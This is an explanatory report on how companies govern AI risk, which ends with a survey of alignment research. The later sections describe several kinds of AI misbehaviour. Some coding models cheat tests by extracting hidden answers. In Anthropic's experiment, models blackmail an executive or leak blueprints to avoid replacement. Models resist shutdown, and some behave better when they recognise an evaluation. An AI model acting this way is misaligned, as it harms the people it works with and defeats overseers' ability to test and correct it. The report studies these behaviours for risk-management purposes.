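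The group had a charter of principles that formally applied to every unit, but head office was still working out how to check compliance. The researchers describe much of this kind of central guidance as advisory, with too little detail and no means of enforcement. Its influence depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether a unit had someone who cared about the subject. Some units measured fairness when they evaluated a model, while others looked only at performance. Teams had tools for checking fairness and explaining a model's results, but they often couldn't tell which measures mattered for their project.

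Accountability was also unclear. High-risk projects often had no single escalation path, and a unit could deal with an incident without telling the rest of the group. If one brand's sales agent learned to mislead customers, another brand could buy the same agent a month later and know nothing about the problem.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues suggest dividing the work. Head office would set minimum standards and define who is responsible for what, a central team would supply tools and training, and each unit would monitor its own systems and report incidents. This is close to the three lines model.

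The study used a different method from McGrath and colleagues but also found that principles are difficult to put into practice. It covers only one company, and its examples are product recommendations, sales forecasts and the choice of marketing audiences. An agent that acts on its own would put more strain on the same arrangements.

### Who owns AI risk now?

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 disagree about who is responsible for AI risk, and the answer seems to depend on who responds.

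In PwC's US survey, 56% of respondents named technical teams as the function with "primary responsibility for driving responsible AI and AI governance". Another option was "Ethics & Risk", so even a full breakdown of the answers couldn't separate ethics offices from risk departments.

PwC asked Irish organisations a nearly identical question in 2026. Data and AI teams were named by 28%, another 28% said responsibility was shared across functions, 21% named IT and engineering, and 12% named legal and compliance. Nobody named the business units. That leaves at most about 11% for "Ethics & Risk", other functions, and respondents who were unsure or said there was no clear owner.

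Privacy professionals give a different picture. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, by the IAPP (an association of privacy professionals) and Credo AI (which sells AI governance software), found that half of AI governance professionals work in ethics, compliance, privacy or legal teams. It draws on a spring 2024 survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries. Later IAPP research, described in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?*, found that 67% of companies give the privacy function the main responsibility for AI governance.

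Both results could be roughly right. Engineers may do most of the daily work while privacy staff run the approvals, and each group probably notices its own share. Schellman's *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026) gives a third account, in which companies still expect a single leader to own the process, the approvals and the consequences. Schellman sells audits and PwC sells responsible AI services, so both benefit if clients conclude that their AI governance needs work.

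The surveys' findings are more consistent on the difficulties. In Ireland, 77% of respondents named turning principles into working processes as a main barrier, and 37% named unclear ownership. Only 28% rated their organisation very effective at setting clear roles and accountability, compared with 52% in the US. EY (2025), which also sells such services, surveyed 975 senior executives in 21 countries in March and April 2025. Although 72% said they had "integrated and scaled" AI in most or all of their initiatives, only a third of companies had the controls to meet every part of EY's own framework.

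Public disclosures give some evidence that doesn't depend on what executives tell a consultant. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) examined what 2,972 companies publish about their use of AI. About 40% reported that the board or a committee oversees AI, but only 12.4% reported a policy to ensure human oversight of AI systems. The report concludes that companies are sidelining ethical issues, including human rights, in their risk management. It uses UNESCO's own recommendation on AI ethics as its benchmark. The real gap could be smaller, because companies may have policies they don't publish.

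Companies seem to pay a lot of attention to the law when deciding which risks to act on. In EY's research on losses from AI, the harm companies reported most often was failing to comply with AI regulations. Among PwC's Irish respondents, 74% reported controls on AI agents' access to data and 72% reported human oversight of agents, but only 37% reported evaluation and testing. Access controls limit what a misaligned agent can do, but somebody has to test the agent or watch its results to find out that it has the wrong goal.

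"Human oversight" may also involve little actual review. In a poll by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, only 36% of respondents said humans approve most AI-generated actions before they happen. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but a company can easily have a human in the loop who sees very little of what the agent does.

### Does ethics ownership weaken a risk?

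Critics of giving the ethics function ownership of a risk can object on grounds of authority, money and scoring. The objection about authority holds for companies like the one Jafari Meimandi and colleagues studied, where units could interpret the central principles as they liked. If an ethics team there owned the risk of misaligned agents, it would be accountable for systems it couldn't change or switch off. But IBM's and Google's panels could refuse a project outright, so the problem lies with advisory bodies rather than with ethics teams in general.

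The evidence on money is thin. In PwC's Irish survey, 65% said their resources for responsible AI were insufficient, and the IAPP research found that 48% of companies lacked the budget to invest in governance professionals. These figures cover AI governance in any department, including engineering. Neither compares the budgets of ethics and security teams, and most security teams probably think they have too little money too.

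Scoring is a more serious problem. The retailer can put a yearly cost on its data leak, but IBM's published questions lead to a judgement about whether a use is acceptable, without giving a probability or cost. More than half of respondents to the IAPP's 2024 survey said a lack of tangible metrics made it hard to report on AI governance. A risk without a number can easily drop off the ranked list the board reads.

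A veto, however, doesn't require a company to quantify the risk. If Google had entered the lending project in a risk register, its managers could have weighed the expected cost of discrimination against a market worth billions, and they might well have chosen the market. The committee treated discrimination as a reason not to proceed, which it could do because it wasn't weighing costs against revenue. This may be a better way to decide about harms that a company can't price. But it works only for projects that reach the committee while there is still a decision to make.

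The best argument for involving an ethics team is that its members ask what a system is for. At the retailer, the security team would see an agent that used its own account and gave nobody else access. The operations team would see software that never crashed and closed three times as many cases as the previous staff. The head of complaints, who owns the risk under most of the corporate schemes, might be getting a bonus for those closures. An ethics reviewer has no stake in the number of closures and has some reason to ask whether customers are better off. PwC presents the shift of responsibility to technical teams as progress because those teams make the decisions, but they also want the system to succeed.

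There is almost no direct evidence about misalignment itself. None of these surveys and studies compares how an ethics team and an engineering team handle the same wrong goal in an AI system. McGrath and colleagues came closest by asking 105 respondents to choose up to three AI risks that worried them most. About 34% chose lack of human control, which ranked second to poor accuracy and reliability at 42%. But they could have meant anything from a loan decision that staff can't override to an agent that resists being switched off.

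Given how these bodies work, ethics ownership seems likely to weaken control of a misalignment risk after launch, when the owner needs to read logs, run tests and change the reward. Before launch, an ethics review with the power to refuse could reduce the same risk. The retailer could make its head of complaints the risk's owner and have the engineers test the agent every week. The ethics board could decide what counts as a solved complaint and block the launch until the reward matches that definition. The board would also need to see the reopened cases after launch, because it could not know when it gave approval what the agent would learn to do next.

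## How do the companies that build advanced AI classify these risks?

The developers of the most capable AI models treat misalignment as a safety problem. In their safety policies, they start from catastrophic harms and identify the capabilities a model would need to cause them. They therefore include a risk mainly because it is severe, whether or not it raises a question of values. The same companies also describe these dangers to investors, in documents about what could reduce the value of their shares.

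### From a severe harm to a release decision

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish such policies, and twelve did so. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared all twelve for SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management.

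Meta's framework is one of the easiest to follow because it describes specific attacks. It starts with catastrophic outcomes, such as an AI system breaking into a large company's network with no human help, even though the company has installed every security update and requires a second login check. For the retailer with two million customers, the result would be the same data leak, but adding the login check would not prevent it.

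Companies next set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the outcome becomes a realistic danger. Meta gives the example of a model that reliably solves complex hacking puzzles as well as a professional. Staff then test for that ability. They have to give the model good tools and instructions, because an attacker would do the same and a careless test could miss what the model can do.

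If a model reaches the threshold, the company must have safeguards for it. At Meta's "critical" level, only a few experts may have access to the model. Someone then decides whether to continue, and Meta says it will stop development if the safeguards don't work. But this promise applies only to a model that would "uniquely enable" the attack, so Meta could continue if a rival's model were equally dangerous.

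Risk managers would recognise most of these steps. The main difference is that the retailer began with a likelihood and a cost, whereas a developer begins with an AI system's ability. Stelling and colleagues found that no developer states how much risk it will accept as a combination of probability and severity.

Some developers quantify severe harm. OpenAI sets the bar at thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such an attack that killed 500 people would cross xAI's threshold but perhaps not OpenAI's. Google DeepMind refers to "severe harm" without defining it.

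### Where misalignment and AI research fit

Nine of the twelve developers monitor two to four kinds of risk, usually CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Stelling and colleagues count AI-driven AI research under loss of control. A system that speeds up the development of its successors could leave people too little time to check them.

None of these categories is called "ethics". Harmful manipulation is the only one that a corporate ethics board would probably consider its responsibility. Discrimination and privacy are missing, but Google DeepMind presents its framework as a complement to Google's existing responsibility and safety practices, which suggests that Google deals with such matters elsewhere.

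OpenAI and Meta say that a risk qualifies if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what already exists, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. The biased hiring tool would probably fail the last two criteria, however many people it harmed. An agent that copies itself onto other companies' servers might meet all five. Stelling and colleagues complain that neither company shows why the risks it left out fail these criteria.

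The three leading developers each classify misalignment differently in their frameworks. OpenAI divides it into several abilities: working alone for long periods, sandbagging (hiding an ability during a test), copying itself, and undermining safeguards. OpenAI sets a separate threshold for AI self-improvement. A model would cross it by producing an advance as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

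Google DeepMind approaches misalignment through "instrumental reasoning", roughly a model's ability to work out that evading its overseers would help it reach a goal. Version 3.0 of its framework has two levels of this ability, but the company calls them exploratory and sets no limit of acceptable risk for them. AI research is a separate category, and its threshold has become vaguer. Version 2.0 gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, while version 3.0 refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

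Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, ties safeguards to a series of AI Safety Levels. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" for safety to address loss of control, but gave no plan for producing one.

The developer Cohere leaves out autonomy and self-replication. It argues that research on these risks lacks mature methods and clear accounts of how the harm would happen. NIST left speculative risks out of its generative AI list for much the same reason. The argument is reasonable, but accepting it means leaving out the risks that a company would have the least chance to learn about from small accidents.

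Listing misalignment as a risk is also easier than preparing for it. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three kinds of safeguards. Containment stops people from stealing a model and stops the model from escaping. Deployment measures, such as filters on what users can ask, prevent misuse. Assurance is evidence that a model is safe even when the other two aren't enough. To provide it, a developer can argue that the model can't cause serious harm, that other measures would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try.

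Assurance is the weakest part of the frameworks' safeguards, with a median score of 6%. For misalignment, the frameworks mostly describe the conditions that would require safeguards but not the safeguards themselves. Google DeepMind says it is "actively researching approaches" for its higher level of instrumental reasoning. OpenAI lists qualities a safe model should have, such as being unable to carry out tasks alone, but gives no way to measure them. Amazon, by contrast, spends nearly three pages on security and names the encryption standards it uses.

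### Who decides, and whether anyone has to stop

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The officer approves relevant training and release decisions and makes sure the policy has enough resources. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer belongs to the first line, which makes decisions, or the second, which challenges them.

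OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends what to do. The company's leaders can act without the group, but a safety committee of the board can reverse their decisions. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in version 2.0 of its framework, then replaced them in version 3.0 with an "appropriate governance function".

None of these is an ethics office, but the industry doesn't completely separate safety from ethics. G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, gives the job to a board of its Chief Responsible AI Officer, Head of Responsible AI, Head of Technology Risk and top lawyer. Microsoft also has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, but its framework doesn't make that officer's duties clear. So a company can classify a danger as a safety risk and still give it to people with responsible AI titles. Whether those people can stop a release probably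 matters more than their titles.

Few frameworks contain a firm promise to stop. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework had one of the stronger ones, a commitment to pause training more capable models if the company couldn't meet the required safeguards. But Anthropic also said it might lower its requirements if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because its own contribution to the risk would be small.

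In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its risk framework, which removed its commitments to pause regardless of what other developers do. It explained the change at length. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with xAI and Google DeepMind, which weakened parts of their frameworks without giving clear reasons.

The case for conditional promises is that a careful developer may achieve little by stopping if a careless one carries on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar point about fixed thresholds. The objection is that developers then measure themselves by one another, so one company that lowers its standards lowers the baseline for the rest. Both accounts of the incentives are plausible. But a retailer can learn much less from a conditional promise than from a firm one about what its supplier would do with a dangerous model.

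### What a system card can show

Developers usually publish a new model's test results in an accompanying system card, also called a model card. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing what it tested, the results for each risk category it tracks, and its reasons for going ahead with the release. A reader can then check whether the company followed its own framework.

Outsiders can hold a model to a company's risk thresholds only if the company publishes a model card and keeps the thresholds in place. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a card, although it had promised to share its results. A draft of xAI's framework had included specific thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final version, published in August, had no such thresholds. Outsiders can therefore no longer hold Grok 4 to them, though the timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because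 of the model.

Misalignment is harder to rate than hacking ability, which a model demonstrates by solving a professional's hacking puzzle. A model that behaves well in a test may do so because it is being tested. According to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*, Anthropic reports in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale that some models acted differently when they seemed to recognise an evaluation. In other tests, models tried to resist shutdown and concealed or manipulated information.

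Anthropic also warns investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A low misalignment rating on a system card is therefore weaker evidence than it looks and could get weaker as models improve, though a high rating would still be informative.

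### Scoring the twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored each framework against 65 criteria they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance.

A company gets 0% on a criterion it doesn't mention, 10% for a bare mention, 25% for a partial answer and 50% for a moderate one. Scores of 75%, 90% and 100% require increasing detail. Wording such as "we will" earns more than "we may consider". The "peer ceiling" is the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best existing commitment on every criterion.

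| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 26% | 32% | 22% | 7% | 11% |
| Analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 21% | 28% | 21% | 13% | 16% |
| Treatment | 21% | 54% | 41% | 38% | 27% | 28% | 23% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 49% | 35% | 12% | 25% | 21% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 34% | 33% | 20% | 18% | 18% |

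The gap between the median (20%) and the ceiling (75%) is widest in governance. Most of the good practices are already in use at one company or another. G42 has a management committee for AI risk, Anthropic has a dedicated risk officer, and OpenAI and the Korean company Naver describe board-level oversight. Hardly any company has more than one or two of these practices. Stelling and colleagues suggest that improving governance is therefore a matter of adopting existing practices, which developers can borrow from banks, airlines and nuclear plants. Analysis and evaluation, with a ceiling of only 39%, may need methods that don't exist yet.

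Microsoft and Amazon are the surprising cases. Both are huge listed companies with long experience of audit and risk management, yet they score 25% and 21% for governance, well behind Anthropic, OpenAI and G42. (They are still slightly above the median, which shows how low the median is.) Stelling and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Governing frontier AI may require different practices from ordinary corporate governance.
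- Companies may not have bothered to carry their governance experience over into their frameworks, or to describe it there.
- Companies may face different incentives or have different capacity. For example, those with less capable models may be under less pressure to publish details.

The scores on individual criteria fit the second explanation best. Microsoft scores highest for naming who owns a risk, describing its governance and mentioning internal audit, but it scores zero for a management risk committee and for a central risk function. Both are standard in corporate risk management, and a company of Microsoft's size presumably has something like them. Amazon scores highest for containment, which is close to the security work it already does for its cloud customers. Amazon seems to have written down what it knew well and left out much of the rest.

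The first explanation is harder to reconcile with the paper's own claim that developers could borrow governance practices from older industries. The third could still be true, since nobody outside the companies knows how they decided what to publish.

The scores measure documents, so a company with good habits but a vague framework would score worse than one that broke detailed promises. They also record whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. The benchmark is demanding by design. G42's third place calls for caution because SaferAI helped write its framework. Other raters rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas Meta is a point ahead here.

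Vague frameworks may also become legally safer, because a developer that promises little has less to violate, unless regulators set a minimum. A California law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. The EU's Code of Practice also requires frameworks from its signatories.

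### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October 2026 that it had filed for an initial public offering. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), includes a section on "risk factors", the things that could hurt an investment in the company.

The risk section of Anthropic's Form S-1 takes up 93 of 335 pages, according to an Associated Press report in Mint. Later versions differ slightly. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November. NDTV Profit counted 97 pages of risks when the company was presenting the offer to investors later that month.

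SpaceX, which competes with Anthropic in AI as well as building rockets, used 38 of more than 250 pages in its own prospectus. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the length of such sections in words:

| Company | Words on risk factors |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 69,800 |
| Quantinuum | 50,400 |
| Meta | 15,600 |

Quantinuum makes quantum computers, which nobody expects to cause human extinction. A long risk section is therefore poor evidence that a company's product is dangerous, because its length also reflects how complex the business is, how cautious its lawyers are and the disclosure habits of the time.

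Anthropic writes in its IPO filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or give it a high degree of autonomy, and that some of its staff share this concern. Models might "resist shutdown" or try something like blackmail to keep running, and the results of "misaligned behavior" could become more severe as models gain autonomy, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

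Press accounts differ on whether this has happened yet. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that Anthropic is describing future systems and doesn't claim that its current model, Claude, behaves this way. NDTV Profit reports that such behaviour occurred in testing. Both could be accurate, because behaviour seen in an artificial test may never occur in ordinary use.

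Anthropic's prospectus also treats AI-driven research as a risk. The company's models write a large and growing share of its code and do some of its safety research. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors, and Anthropic says such flaws could be "difficult to detect or remediate". But the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is for AI to improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. On that reading, the prospectus presents this ability as both a risk and the company's strategy, whereas a safety framework treats it as a threshold to guard.

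### Why a risk factor has no score

Companies publish risk factors mainly to limit their liability. The State of AI, a news site, describes a risk factor as a legal representation to prospective investors of what managers believe could go wrong. Investors can sue a company that left out an important danger if its shares fall when the danger comes to light. A clear warning gives the company a much better defence.

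This encourages a company to list everything and commit itself to very little. Adding one more remote danger has almost no downside, but giving it a probability would create a number that might turn out to be wrong. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The warnings that the press quotes from the filing contain no such figure, and the SEC doesn't supply one either. The cover page states that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate.

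If the retailer sold shares, its prospectus would probably include a warning that criminals might steal customer data, which could harm its business. Investors wouldn't learn that the login check cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 2%, or who was responsible for the database. A risk register needs those details, but a prospectus can meet its legal requirements without them.

The order and length of the section also don't show which risks matter most. The SEC requires a summary when risk factors run to more than 15 pages, and Anthropic's has 18 points. The section lists existential risk alongside the loss of key staff, local opposition to data centres and the cost of computing power. The passage closest to a ranking concerns the danger to the world rather than to shareholders. Vesti.bg's *Спешен въпрос за 2 трилиона долара и края на света* reports that Anthropic describes losing control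 of sufficiently powerful AI as potentially a global security threat of the highest order.

When addressing shareholders, Anthropic describes each danger in terms of damage to the company. If models advance faster than its safety measures, this could lead to accidents, regulation and a worse reputation. A serious accident at another developer could cause a public backlash that hurts Anthropic as well. This is risk in ISO 31000's sense, an effect on the organisation's own objectives. Harm to people outside the company, who would suffer most, is mentioned mainly because it could lead to lawsuits and new rules.

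Companies can treat even plainly ethical questions as commercial risks. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic discusses whether its models might have moral status, and lists possible claims about consent, welfare and "digital slavery" among the risks to its business.

Anthropic's prospectus also lists the company's own safeguards as risks, under the heading "Risks Related to our Governance Structure". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company elects a majority of the board. These arrangements are supposed to help Anthropic act responsibly, so a safety framework can count them as controls, but they are a risk to investors because they could lead the company to turn down profitable deals.

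Most of the attention has gone to how alarming the filing is, but thezvi thinks Anthropic plays down the danger to look like a normal company. In his view, it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as routine. The length of the section doesn't refute him, because ordinary business risks fill so much of it. Still, the filing is frank by the usual standard of corporate disclosure. Few of the companies that the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO studied reported even a policy on human oversight of AI.

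Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. In risk management terms, the company can't rely on sharing this risk. It can only reduce the risk, avoid it by not building or releasing a model, or accept it on behalf of people who never agreed to it.

Investors were apparently not put off. By the fourth day of Anthropic's presentations, they had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, according to NDTV Profit. They may have judged the danger small, but they also have little reason to factor it into the share price because, as thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform the same if AI kills everyone.

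## What does alignment research study that corporate frameworks leave out?

Corporate frameworks name some of the faults that alignment researchers study. EY lists reward hacking, and IBM's entry on misaligned actions includes deception and goals that don't fit a new situation. The frameworks mostly leave out how these faults arise and why ordinary testing can miss them. None of them has an obvious place for a model that behaves differently because it detects that it is being tested.

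### Reward hacking

Developers train many coding models through reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. The model typically receives software with a known fault and earns the reward if its repaired version passes hidden tests. Nobody has to read the code, so developers can run the process on a huge scale. But a model that finds the answers earns the same reward as one that repairs the fault, so the training strengthens both behaviors equally.

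In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether nine coding models would look for existing answers instead of working them out. Each model attempted 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, three times per task. Gui had removed the answers and blocked the internet, but nearly every model still searched for them, mostly on the hardest tasks. Gui argues that the models learned this habit in earlier training, where developers had left answers where the models could find them. That is plausible, although Gui couldn't observe the training. The study is a small preprint, and its definition of cheating includes some searches that an honest engineer might make, so it is better evidence that the habit is widespread than of how often it occurs.

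*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports much lower figures for a different set of models, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Both results could be right, because Gui counted attempts on tasks chosen for their difficulty. If difficulty triggers this behavior, the retailer's complaints agent might handle easy cases properly and close only the hard ones without solving them. A reviewer sampling closed cases at random would then see mostly good work.

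Cheating also makes it hard to measure what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tries to find a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

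METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends on how it treats such attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
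| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

All three estimates come from the same set of runs, yet the highest is more than 20 times the lowest. METR doesn't consider any of them robust. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond what METR can reliably measure with its tasks. Based partly on other test scores that OpenAI shared, METR believes the model isn't far ahead of its rivals.

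METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A company that compares suppliers by this kind of score should at least ask how the evaluator counted cheating.

### Goal misgeneralisation

A system can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. *Institutional AI* (2026) retells the standard example, from the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go there. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran to the right-hand end and ignored the coin.

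In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had led to the same behaviour, so the reward couldn't favour one over the other. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this "goal-environment ambiguity". If the agent then keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Unlike reward hacking, it doesn't involve exploiting a gap in the scoring; it happens because training never included a case that would have separated the two goals.

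Suppose the retailer fixes its complaints agent by rewarding it only when customers confirm that their problem is solved. In training, the complaints are all about late, missing or broken goods, and a refund satisfies almost everyone. The agent could learn to give refunds rather than solve problems. Then a customer reports that her kettle gave her an electric shock. The agent refunds her and she confirms she is satisfied, but nobody warns the other people who own the same kettle.

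In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how an agent's training history affects the goals it ends up with. They trained agents in small computer-generated mazes to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents learned one goal, and another 96 learned two, one after the other. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tried 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, some with colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

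The agents' choices in these new mazes were mostly predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. For about 90% of the pairs they had held back, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. Goals from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. When the two goals had a feature in common, reversing the order of the stages could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

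The experiment used mazes with coloured shapes, which are very different from customer service work, and it doesn't show that large language models keep old goals to the same extent. But developers also train those models in several stages. If the models do keep old goals, a company that adjusts a purchased model with its own data can't assume that the new training has replaced what the model learned before. It would need to test the model in situations its own data doesn't cover.

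### Deceptive behaviour

Researchers use "deceptive" for behaviour that misleads people about what a system is doing. They wouldn't normally use it for a chatbot that invents a court case, even though the chatbot's statement is false. When METR (2026) rates an incident for deception, it looks at the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to users or erasing records.

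METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived people. METR began collecting the cases for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The cases come from public documents, private reports by companies, and METR's own tests. They show that such behaviour occurs but not how often, because nobody has counted the tasks that agents completed honestly.

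The best-known experiment on harmful behaviour by agents is a 2025 study in which Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played an agent that could read all of a fictional company's emails and send its own without approval. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair, which the agent could use to blackmail him. In another, a supposed competitor asked for confidential defence blueprints.

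Anthropic varied two conditions. In some versions, emails said the company would replace the agent with a new model that day. In others, the agent had instructions to serve American interests while the company was moving towards a more global strategy. Anthropic ran each version 100 times per model and classified the results with another Claude model and some simple text matching.

| Model | Blackmail: replacement and goal conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal conflict only |
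|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 0% | About 0% | 44% |

Anthropic calls this behaviour agentic misalignment, in which a model chooses a harmful action on its own to pursue a goal. Some models also deceived people. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told the executive's wife about the affair in an email disguised as an automated alert, citing a company policy that didn't exist.

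When Anthropic removed both the replacement threat and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Llama 4 Maverick. Direct instructions reduced both behaviors but did not eliminate them. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, blackmail fell from 96% to 37% and leaks fell from 96% to 75%.

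Critics say these scenarios were contrived, and they have a good case. Anthropic deliberately closed off the harmless options. For instance, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the board was unreachable. The important facts were also unusually close together, which may have prompted the models to use them. Anthropic also repeatedly revised the prompts to make two of its own models misbehave more. It acknowledges these limits, and said at the time that it knew of no such misbehavior in real use.

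The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate how often a company's email agent will blackmail somebody. But the results for other developers' models are harder to dismiss, because Anthropic hadn't adjusted the prompts to make those models fail. A model's results can also differ sharply between columns of the table. GPT-4.1 didn't blackmail anyone when it faced only replacement, but it leaked the blueprints in 99 of 100 runs when its goal conflicted with the company's. A buyer who saw only one of those results would be badly misled about the model.

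Anthropic's models have improved on this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes agentic misalignment as one of several problems that came to light during Claude 4's training. Anthropic then changed its safety training, and reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score, meaning that it never uses blackmail in the test. However, a follow-up by Anthropic found other failures in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records and hid a code change. The improvement may well be real, but a perfect score on one test doesn't show that a model would behave well in a different one.

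### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It matters to a buyer if the model also behaves worse outside the test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. The researchers collected 746 records of conversations and agents' work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model read records and answered questions about whether they came from a test. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.8 means roughly that, given one test record and one real record, the model would rate the test record as more test-like 80% of the time.

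The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best. Li and colleagues found that the scores partly reflected the style of the model that produced the real conversations, so they corrected for this. The models were asked directly about somebody else's record, so the results don't prove that they would notice a test without being asked.

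*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that models also distinguish test prompts from real ones internally. In all six models studied, a simple classifier could tell the two apart fairly well from the model's internal activity.

The evidence on whether models act on their ability to recognise tests is mixed. Anthropic ran a scenario 500 times in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive, and asked the model to consider first whether it was in a test. The model said it was in a test in 64.8% of runs, and blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those. It said the situation was real in 21.4% of runs, and blackmailed him in 55.1% of those. This seems to partly answer the complaint that such scenarios are contrived, because the model behaved worse when it described the scenario as real. But Anthropic cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produced its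 behaviour.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 experiment by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on their behaviour. However, Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test, which changed behaviour relevant to safety. A model's statements about a test may be a poor guide to whether recognising the test affects its behaviour.

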